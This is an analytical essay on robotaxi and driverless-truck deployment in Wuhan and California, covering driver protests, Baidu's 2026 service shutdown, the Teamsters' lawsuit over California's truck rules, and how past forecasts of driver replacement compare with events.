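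The best-known protest was a petition from a taxi company, Wuhan Jianshe, which asked the city to restrict the robotaxis. The company said four of its 159 taxis had stopped operating since April because drivers' income had fallen sharply. The petition spread widely online, along with complaints that Baidu was taking work from people who had few other options. At 20 rides a day each, 400 robotaxis would do the work of about 500 drivers making 16 trips a day, a small number in a city of more than 13 million people. But the drivers' complaint had some basis, since the later study by Yu et al. found that the robotaxis cut taxi drivers' daily income by about a tenth.

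The authorities kept supporting the industry. In July 2024, during the dispute, national ministries named Wuhan one of 20 trial areas for connected and automated vehicles. A city regulation to promote such vehicles took effect in March 2025. Baidu reported 899,000 Apollo Go rides across all cities in the second quarter of 2024 and 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025. Those totals show no sign that officials slowed the service to protect taxi drivers.

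### The failure of March 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, between 80 and 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on Wuhan's ring roads and other main roads. 凤凰网 (ifeng), a Chinese news site, reported that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, triggering a safety procedure that stopped them where they were. Several other vehicles rear-ended them. One passenger, unable to get help through the car's emergency button or phone, spent nearly two hours on an elevated road until traffic police arrived.

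The police blamed a system fault and reported no injuries. Baidu had not published a detailed explanation by early September. If the cars did lose their connection, the failure was worse than Waymo's in the San Francisco power cut, because Baidu's cars apparently couldn't leave a fast road by themselves, while Waymo's were waiting for answers from overloaded staff.

Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service the next day. The cars returned in August, but only in outer districts, where traffic is lighter. Users in one district got rides normally, while some in another waited a long time without getting a car.

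China also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits. Tessier (2026, *Robotaxis en Chine*) linked the freeze to the Baidu failure and reported that approvals were gradually resuming, with a test license in Shenzhen for the software company Momenta. By late July permits were in force again after a suspension of several months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). In October the carmaker XPENG got approval to start public trials throughout Guangzhou (Monika, 2026, *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*).

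The stated reason for all this was safety. Officials may also have welcomed a pause for the taxi drivers' sake, but the new requirements concern the technology. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote assistance with its own software. A company that meets this requirement will have a more dependable robotaxi and may need fewer remote staff.

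Apollo Go is still growing outside Wuhan. According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), it had reached 30 cities worldwide by October and covered about 34 million kilometers (21 million miles) in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo covered 33.3 million miles in California alone. Baidu doesn't seem to have published a current fleet size or a ride count for the quarter. About 1,200 cars could have covered Apollo Go's distance if they drove as far each day as Waymo's, but the real fleet could be larger because many of the Wuhan cars spent part of the quarter in parking lots.

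In November Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times better than that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record* (2026). That may be true of crashes per mile, but passengers and city officials also have reason to care about a hundred cars stopping at once, which has no equivalent in a human workforce.

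The shutdown also makes it possible to test how robotaxis affect taxi drivers' income, though nobody seems to have published such a test yet. If robotaxis had been reducing that income by 10.9 percent, removing them should have raised it by about 12 percent, since $1/(1-0.109) \approx 1.12$. Researchers with daily income records could look for that rise in April 2026 and for a smaller fall in the outer districts after August.

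### California's weight limit and two vetoes

California let companies test driverless cars but excluded vehicles rated at 10,001 pounds or more, from large delivery vans to tractor-trailers. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could change this without a new law, because in 2012 the legislature had given it the job of writing the safety rules for automated vehicles.

The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, expected the DMV to lift the limit and asked the legislature to act first. Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2023, would have required a trained human operator in any automated vehicle above that weight. La's *Regulate driverless trucks* explains that the bill would also have required manufacturers to report collisions within 10 days and the DMV to report to the legislature by 2029 or five years after testing began. The operator requirement was therefore meant to last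 at least until the DMV's report.

The union cited both safety and jobs. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher of the California Labor Federation estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state (Fortune, 2023). The governor's office was more worried about losing the industry. Newsom's adviser Dee Dee Myers warned that Texas and Arizona were trying to lure companies, and their investment and jobs, away from California (Roberts, 2023, *Autonomous Shockwaves Start to Hit Home*).

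Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, saying existing rules "presently and sufficiently" governed the technology (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*, 2023). A year later the legislature passed a similar bill, AB 2286, and Newsom vetoed that too. Lockridge (2024) wrote that the second bill would have "effectively banned" automated trucks.

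The cost figures from Aurora's business support that claim, even though the bill would have allowed the trucks as long as somebody was on board. On the earlier assumptions, a human-driven truck costs a carrier 116 cents a mile for the driver, the truck and insurance. Adding Aurora's software at 85 cents raises that to 201 cents if the carrier still has to pay a driver's wage. The operator would probably need the same rest as a trucker, so the truck couldn't run through the night to recover the added cost. A carrier would have little reason to buy the software unless it greatly reduced crashes.

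Even after the vetoes, the DMV's weight limit kept driverless trucks out of California. The limit stayed in force until 2026 and was stricter than the rule the union had asked for.

That rule may have saved few jobs. Aurora began driverless deliveries only in 2025, so for most of the decade California had no driverless freight trucks to keep out. The state mainly lost testing. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that automated trucking advanced significantly in Texas over the same period.

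### The 2026 rules and the first permits

The DMV lifted the limit on April 28, 2026. A company now has to go through three phases, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026):

1. It tests its trucks with a safety driver for 500,000 miles.
2. It tests them without a driver for another 500,000 miles.
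3. It applies to use them commercially, with a structured argument that the vehicles, software and operations are safe.

Cars need only 50,000 miles in each phase. The requirement for trucks delays small test fleets much more than large ones. A company with five trucks, each driving 2,000 miles a week, would need 50 weeks for each phase, so it would take nearly two years before it could apply to start a commercial service. With 50 trucks, it could finish each phase in five weeks.

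Even if a fleet drove 500,000 miles without a collision, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it averages fewer than one collision every 167,000 miles.

California also requires robotaxi companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and to tell their vehicles to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an order. The DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet and restrict where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles operate. The rules let public agencies and universities run automated passenger vehicles of up to 14,001 pounds. A full-size city bus weighs much more, so most of the state's bus drivers are probably unaffected for now.

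The permits Aurora and Kodiak received in August cover only the first phase. Popa reported that a safety driver has to stay behind the wheel and that the trucks can't test on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less unless they are taking a direct route between destinations. Kodiak began with a handful of trucks, mostly around its office in Mountain View. Its chief executive, Don Burnette, called the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation," according to Lockridge (2026) in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*.

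Some employers also welcomed the change. In ABC7's *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback*, William Hall, who owns a container-trucking company at the Port of Oakland, said the biggest problems for any trucking company were finding drivers, keeping them and keeping them out of accidents. He expects driverless trucks to make all this easier. But Viscelli found some of the industry's lowest pay in port trucking, and low pay may be a large part of why companies have trouble keeping drivers.

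### The Teamsters' lawsuit

Teamsters California sued on August 5 in Alameda County. Its main claim is that the DMV didn't publish the detailed economic assessment that state agencies must complete before they adopt a "major" regulation. The DMV instead used a simpler procedure meant for rules with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year, according to Teamsters California (2026). The union doesn't argue that driverless trucks are illegal in themselves.

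The two sides' estimates are far apart. Riquelmy, in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*, gives these figures from the union's complaint:

| | DMV | Teamsters |
|---|---|---|
| Economic impact | $5.8 million | $288 million in direct costs in the first year, or $576 million with indirect costs |
| Jobs eliminated | none | eventually more than 200,000 |

The union's cost estimate is mostly what truck developers would spend in California on buildings, vehicles, test drivers and technicians. Much of this spending would be good for the state's economy, but the law counts both benefits and costs toward the total. The direct figure looks high for the first year, since it is slightly more than Aurora's entire loss for the second quarter of 2026 and the two companies are so far testing only a few trucks in the state. But the union only needs to show that the total will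 exceed $50 million.

The job figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods. Driverless trucks can't take commercial work from California drivers until their developers have finished both test phases, and the first phase requires drivers, so the DMV's estimate of zero could be right for the first year even if it is badly wrong for the next twenty.

The union's figure of 200,000 covers essentially all the state's employed semi-truck drivers, including those who work locally. If 29 percent of them are long-haul drivers, as in the Transportation Department's national study, about 58,000 are in the most exposed group. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) includes an even larger estimate of around 400,000 jobs. That is more than Viscelli's 294,000 for the whole country, although the Teamsters have used Viscelli's study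 to support their case.

The suit also alleges that the DMV failed to consider the danger to other motorists. Peter Finn, the union's co-chair, points to Waymo's safety problems and says the risks grow "exponentially" with trucks up to 16 times heavier. A vehicle's kinetic energy is $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$, so it rises in proportion to weight and to the square of speed. An 80,000-pound truck at 65 miles per hour has about 55 times as much energy as a 5,000-pound car at 35. That is a reason to demand strong evidence before removing the driver, but it doesn't show that software drives worse, because a truck with a human driver has just as much energy. Waymo's crashes are also weak evidence about the trucks, since other companies wrote the trucks' software.

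The DMV declined to comment on the suit. The R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) calls the union's new course "obstructionist" and argues that the Teamsters have historically adapted to new transportation technology. The historical point is fair, but the earlier vehicles still needed drivers.

The court does not seem to have ruled by early December. If the union wins, the court could cancel the rules and the permits might lapse with them. The DMV could then carry out the assessment and adopt much the same rules again.

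The governor's election may matter more. CBS News (2026) projected that Xavier Becerra won the governorship in November, and the Teamsters say he has promised to reverse the truck rules. Driverless trucks had become a "political litmus test" for Democratic candidates who wanted union support, according to *California politics could cause a reversal on autonomous trucks* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). The promise stands out because Becerra made few policy commitments in the campaign (LAist, *Xavier Becerra is California’s next governor*, 2026). Repealing the rules through the DMV could take a while, since adopting them took about a year from the first formal proposal. Signing a new version of the human-operator bill, which the legislature has already passed twice, might be quicker.

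### Safety concerns have stopped more vehicles than job losses

In both places, governments acted faster on safety than on jobs. Wuhan's drivers couldn't get the robotaxis restricted, but the service stopped within a day after cars stalled one night. In November 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo from freeways after its cars drove into construction zones, calling this "an imminent hazard to public safety," and Waymo paused freeway rides in every city, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Ride-hailing drivers presumably regained some longer trips, but only until Waymo satisfies the regulator.

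This helps explain why the Teamsters talk so much about safety. Relying on that argument is also risky, because it gets weaker as the software improves. A union that wants to protect jobs even if driverless trucks turn out to be safer will eventually have to argue for that directly.

Drivers' own efforts have so far mostly delayed deployment. None of the main conditions in California's truck rules requires a company to retrain drivers, keep them on or compensate them. Displaced drivers in Wuhan don't seem to have received compensation either.

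### What a year's delay would cost

Slowing adoption is easiest to justify when it gives drivers time to retire or find other work. In the Transportation Department study, layoffs in long-haul trucking begin when automation takes over more than about 12 percent of drivers' remaining work each year. A limit that kept adoption below that rate could prevent layoffs while still allowing automated trucks on the road. Older drivers would benefit most, since they have the least time to recover the cost of retraining.

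Robotaxis are the best case for estimating the cost, because Waymo has a long safety record. Suppose California had banned its cars for a year, and people had driven the same distance instead. At the third-quarter rate, that is about 133 million miles. Using the injury-crash rates from Waymo's comparison, the ban would have caused about

$$133 \times (3.77 - 0.67) \approx 410$$

additional crashes with a reported injury. If ride-hailing drivers have half as many such crashes per mile as the average driver, the number drops to about 160. The ban would have preserved the work of around 5,000 full-time drivers, so the cost would be one injury crash for every 12 to 31 jobs protected for a year. Most of the injuries would be minor. If some of Waymo's rides are new demand, the ban would both protect fewer jobs and cause fewer crashes.

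Riders could also lose money. Waymo drives about 69 million paid miles a year in California, and by the earlier estimate automation saves $1.42 in labor per mile, before the cost of the car. That is about $98 million a year, or nearly $20,000 for each full-time driver. Passengers might save this much in future, but in the spring of 2025 a Waymo ride in San Francisco still cost more than an Uber.

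A tax could share that saving without giving up the safety benefit. A fee of 70 cents per paid mile would raise about $49 million a year, or nearly $10,000 per full-time driver displaced. It would be difficult to find the people to compensate, because the loss is spread among many part-time drivers who each lose a few fares. A fee that high might also slow the spread of robotaxis if the remaining saving didn't cover the cost of the cars.

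The case for caution is stronger for driverless trucks, because their safety record is still too short to show whether delaying them saves lives or leads to more deaths. The financial cost of waiting also looks modest. A saving of 13 cents a mile is about 6 percent of the $2 a mile that Aurora plans to charge for a complete service, and freight is only part of what shoppers pay for goods.

But a ban can make the eventual change more abrupt. If California kept driverless trucks out until they were common in Texas and Arizona, carriers could bring in large fleets of proven vehicles as soon as the state lifted the ban. California's drivers would keep their jobs longer, but might then lose them faster than drivers in Texas did.

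## Forecasts of when drivers would be replaced, checked against events

Whether a delay like California's helps drivers depends on how soon driverless vehicles would otherwise take their work. People have been predicting when this will happen for more than a decade. Most of the optimistic predictions whose dates have passed were wrong, but the forecasters made different kinds of mistakes.

### What the companies promised

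The people building the cars made some of the boldest forecasts. *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy* (Leonard, Mindell and Stayton, 2020), a research brief for an MIT task force, collects several early ones. In 2011 Sebastian Thrun of Google wrote that its prototypes could "drive anywhere a car can legally drive." The next year Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could experience this. The table shows how Brin's forecast turned out, along with later ones by John Zimmer, a co-founder of Lyft, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive.

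| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020 |
| Zimmer, 2016: automated cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Almost none did, and Lyft sold its self-driving unit that year |
| Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxi service until June 2025 |
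| Musk, July 2025: Tesla robotaxis available to half the US population | End of 2025 | Rides in Austin and the San Francisco area, with an employee in each car |

Brin was only about three years late, but he predicted that people would be able to ride in such cars, not that the cars would replace many drivers. Zimmer and Musk predicted large-scale replacement and were much further off.

Musk was wrong mainly about what Tesla's software could do. Tesla planned to turn its customers' cars into robotaxis with a software update, so it didn't need to buy a fleet, but it had no software that could drive those cars without supervision. Regulation is a poor explanation, because Texas had allowed driverless cars since 2017. Even in October 2026, Tesla had nowhere near as many robotaxis as Waymo's 4,000, let alone a million.

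### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

In 2013 two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, published *The Future of Employment*, which became famous for its estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. With other researchers, they judged by hand whether machines could do each of 70 occupations, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model to reproduce those judgments from official ratings of job requirements such as manual dexterity, persuasion and caring for others, and applied the model to 702 occupations.

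The table compares their results for drivers with the 2018 job counts reported by Leonard and colleagues and the latest counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Drivers | Probability of automation | US jobs, 2018 | US jobs, 2024 or 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks | 0.79 | 1,958,800 | 2,235,100 |
| Delivery | 0.69 (light trucks), 0.98 (driver/sales workers) | 1,449,100 | 1,531,300 |
| Buses | 0.67 (transit), 0.89 (school) | 681,400 | 546,100 |
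| Taxis, ride-hailing, shuttles and chauffeured cars | 0.89 | 370,400 | 455,700 |

Driving jobs grew by about 7 percent overall. The numbers in the last two rows changed partly because the Bureau reclassified some drivers from one group to the other. Together, those two groups shrank by about 5 percent.

This growth doesn't refute Frey and Osborne. They wrote that high-risk jobs were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two," which could run to 2033. They also said they weren't estimating how many jobs employers would automate, since that depends on wages, regulation and public resistance. Their figure of 0.79 for truckers was the probability that the job could be automated, but people often quoted it as a forecast that 79 percent of truckers would lose their jobs.

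So far, the figure for taxi drivers looks like a good forecast of what software can do. The model seems to have been worse at accounting for drivers' tasks other than driving. Its estimates ranked school bus drivers as easier to automate than city bus drivers, although much of a school bus driver's job is looking after children.

### Half of truckers by 2030

In *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organization linked to the OECD, projected that automated trucks could reduce the need for drivers in the United States and Europe by 50 to 70 percent by 2030. In one scenario, up to 4.4 million of 6.4 million jobs would become redundant.

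This forecast has four years left to run, but it is almost certain to be wrong for the United States. Half of today's heavy-truck jobs is about 1.1 million, and replacing them would take about 560,000 driverless trucks even if each did the work of two drivers. In the middle of 2026, Aurora and Kodiak together had about 60, some with observers on board. That fleet would have to double every three to four months to reach 560,000 by the end of 2030.

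Automating highway driving alone would also not be enough to fulfill the projection. According to the Transportation Department study, only about 29 percent of American heavy-truck drivers are long-haul, so replacing all of them with software by 2030 would still reduce the number of drivers by well under half.

### How the skeptics did

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to teach at MIT, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. The table uses the dates in his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026.

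| Driverless taxi service | No earlier than | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in 2020 |
| In 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo reached 10 in February 2026 |
| In 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 |
| In a major US city, between any two places in a limited area | 2032 | Waymo already offered something very close |

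Brooks has already marked the 50-city prediction as correct. He expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026 and didn't think it could grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo tripled its cities in 2026, so he underestimated its growth, but he is probably still right about the date. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that Waymo lists 15 more US cities as "up next," which would bring it only to 30.

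A "no earlier than" forecast is also easier to get right than an ordinary one. It fails only if the event comes early, so a forecaster can avoid being wrong by choosing a late enough date. The last row of the table is therefore the most informative. On an ordinary reading, Brooks was years too pessimistic, because Waymo's passengers in San Francisco choose where to go, much as Uber's do.

Brooks objects that Waymo hasn't delivered what companies promised in 2018, because people still help the cars. Besides the remote staff, he points to gig workers who find jobs through an app called Honk. Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* says that Waymo pays them around $20 for tasks such as shutting a door a passenger left open. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether robotaxis make money.

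I think this is a fair point about what the software can do, but it doesn't help drivers much, because one remote assistant for every 43 cars still means 43 cars without drivers. Depots cost more than remote assistance, so cheaper cleaning and charging might improve profits more than fewer interventions would.

Leonard and colleagues made the forecast that has held up best. In July 2020 they expected that widespread driverless service would take at least a decade, spread region by region, and come later to places with cold winters. They also expected new jobs in remote management, but weren't sure these would be good jobs. Six years later, Waymo operates mostly in warm cities, and Aurora's driverless routes are all in the South and Southwest. The decade isn't over, though, and Waymo's Denver service, which opened in September, will test the prediction about cold winters.

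### Late software and slower rollout

Many of these forecasts predicted both when software would be able to drive and how quickly companies would then replace drivers. Waymo was carrying the public without drivers in 2020, three years after Brin's deadline, but it did not reach ten cities until more than five years later.

Part of that second delay was still due to limited capability, since the early cars couldn't handle freeways or much bad weather. Cost was another factor. Waymo's first commercial robotaxi, the Jaguar, cost more than $100,000, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) analysis *Autonomous vehicles* (2026). Newer models cost around $70,000, and Baidu says its own car now costs less than $30,000. The IEA also says city-by-city testing and approval slowed the rollout.

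Regulation kept driverless freight trucks out of California for years. On Texas highways, regular driverless freight service didn't start until 2025 because the software and its safety case weren't ready, not because of regulation.

The skeptics tended to be too pessimistic. Brooks was roughly right about how slowly driverless taxis would spread, but he underestimated what they could do within a single city.

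### Driverless vehicles and drivers worldwide

The world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 cars in about 20 cities, by the IEA's count. The research firm BloombergNEF expected it to reach 18,500 in 2026, according to Robeco's *Robot on board*. That forecast dates from January, before Baidu's long shutdown in Wuhan. No full count for 2026 seems to be available yet.

Based on Waymo's mileage, one robotaxi does the work of about 2.2 full-time drivers, so 8,000 robotaxis would do the work of about 17,600. Driverless mine trucks have replaced up to 23,000 driving jobs, as estimated earlier. By the end of 2025, mining may therefore have lost at least as many driving jobs as robotaxis had replaced, though it hardly features in the famous forecasts.

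Together that is about 40,000 jobs. With 18,500 robotaxis, it would be more than 60,000. There is no reliable count of the world's professional drivers, but the United States has 4.8 million driving jobs, and China has issued more than seven million ride-hailing permits. Driverless vehicles do the work of roughly half a percent of those two groups combined. The effect is much larger in San Francisco, but drivers in most cities do not yet compete with driverless vehicles.

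### Waymo's targets for 2026 and 2027

In February 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company would pass one million paid US rides a week by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Waymo announced 500,000 a week in late March. On November 17 a spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million," as FutureSearch notes.

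The real number is probably higher than that phrase suggests, since California alone had 357,000 rides a week in September. But even if all 4,000 of Waymo's cars gave 24 rides a day, about the most that its California cars give, the total would be 672,000 a week. At that rate, a million rides a week would take about 6,000 cars.

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that Waymo wanted 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and Stumpf added that it was aiming for 8,000 by the end of 2026. Waymo had 4,000 in mid-October, so it would have to add about 385 a week to reach 8,000 in time. It had more than 3,000 in December 2025, according to Sherwood News, which means it had been adding fewer than 25 a week since then. Growing from 8,000 to 20,000 during 2027 would take about 230 a week. Factory deliveries can increase quite suddenly, but Waymo also has to find depots,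 staff and passengers for the cars.

The target for cities is harder to judge because sources describe it differently. According to Hong, Waymo said it would expand into more than 20 additional cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo. Quartz described the goal as operating or testing in 20 cities, which is much easier to meet. Waymo has gone from six metropolitan areas in February to 15 cities, and in October it was still only testing in London and Tokyo.

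Expansion is also expensive. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. If all of that loss were Waymo's, it would be about $315 per ride, assuming half a million rides a week. Much of the money presumably goes to research and new cities, so an ordinary ride may lose far less, but Waymo's growth still depends on investors and lenders.

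### How the doubling time changes the date

Forecasters often assume that a small fleet will keep doubling at a steady rate. If robotaxis have a share $s$ of rides now, and that share doubles every $T$ months, the time they need to reach a larger share $S$ is

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{S}{s}.$$

Suppose robotaxis have 1 percent of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2026, a made-up but plausible figure. Their share would have to double 3.3 times to reach 10 percent and 5.6 times to reach 50 percent. The table uses four doubling times calculated from Waymo's figures or plans.

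| Doubling time | Based on | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Plan for 20,000 cars | 2028 | 2029 |
| 11 months | Rides, April 2025 to March 2026 | 2030 | 2032 |
| 20 months | California rides, year to September 2026 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 24 months | Fleet, December 2025 to October 2026 | 2033 | 2038 |

The second row comes from InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. All the dates in the last column are probably too early, because growth usually slows as a company runs out of customers who are easy to win.

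It is hard to choose among the rows because the trend depends on so few companies and events. Hubbard calculates that Waymo gave about 315,000 rides a week in California in June, an average of 288,000 in July and August, and 357,000 in September. A forecaster would have seen a decline in August but, by October, a jump of 24 percent in a month. The pause in freeway service probably explains part of the dip. A single software problem or permit can change the whole trend, as Baidu's shutdown did in China.

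Small differences in doubling time also lead to large differences in fleet size. The IEA's estimates of the world's robotaxi fleet in 2035 range from 700,000 to three million. Starting from 8,000 cars in 2025, the fleet would have to double about every 19 months to reach the low estimate and about every 14 months to reach the high one.

### Current forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s

Morgan Stanley's *Robotaxis Enter the Fast Lane* forecasts 2.5 million robotaxis in 2035, near the top of that range. The bank expects operating costs to fall by about 20 percent in three years, which would help the industry come close to breaking even by 2028.

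The car-industry research firm S&P Global Mobility (2026) is more cautious. It expects annual sales of robotaxis and similar vehicles to rise from fewer than 10,000 in 2025 to about 500,000 in 2035, still less than 1 percent of new light vehicles. If sales grew at a steady rate, companies would buy about 1.5 million over the decade. In the firm's *Autonomous Vehicle Reality Check* (2023), its analyst Jeremy Carlson called sales of hundreds of thousands a year before 2030 "quite likely". With steady growth, the newer forecast implies only about 50,000 sales in 2029, so the firm seems to have become less optimistic, unless the two forecasts count different vehicles.

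The S&P projection most relevant to American drivers is that robotaxis will provide about 10 percent of ride-hailing trips by 2030 and reach parity with human drivers around 2041, Quartz reports. If parity means half of all trips and robotaxis provide 1 percent now, the projection implies a sharp slowdown, with their share doubling about every 14 months until the end of 2030 and every four or five years after that.

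The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, projects 12 percent more taxi and ride-hailing jobs in 2035 than in 2025. If robotaxis' share of trips rose smoothly between S&P's dates, it would be about 23 percent in 2035. For both forecasts to be right, total trips would then have to grow by about 45 percent, assuming each driver still made as many trips as now. That is possible over ten years, especially if fares fall, but the Bureau doesn't predict it. Its projection assumes that technology advances at its historical pace.

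Tunay Tunca and colleagues, in the 2026 study that WTOP describes, argue that Uber and Lyft will keep an advantage over robotaxi companies, which have to buy more cars to serve more riders. Uber and Lyft can take a smaller commission to attract more drivers, who bring their own cars. Tunca says this advantage will last unless robotaxi fares fall to about half of ride-hailing fares, which he thinks is unlikely in the next five to ten years.

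The cost of cars may be a smaller obstacle than this suggests. The 16,000 cars Waymo wants to add would cost about $1.1 billion at $70,000 each, and the company borrowed $5 billion in October. The price threshold matters more, because S&P projects that robotaxi rides will eventually be over 60 percent cheaper than a single ride with a human driver. That would bring them below $1.30 a mile, from the current $3.25.

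Waymo's costs don't seem low enough for that yet. By the earlier estimates, support staff cost 77 cents per paid mile. A $70,000 car that lasts five years at Waymo's recent mileage adds about 39 cents, which leaves 14 cents for electricity, insurance, repairs and everything else. A $30,000 car would leave 36 cents. Waymo would probably need cheaper cars and fewer empty miles to reach S&P's price. Tunca could therefore easily be right about the next five years, even if S&P is eventually right.

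But Tunca's claim is mainly about whether Uber and Lyft survive, which they could do with human drivers working only the busiest hours.
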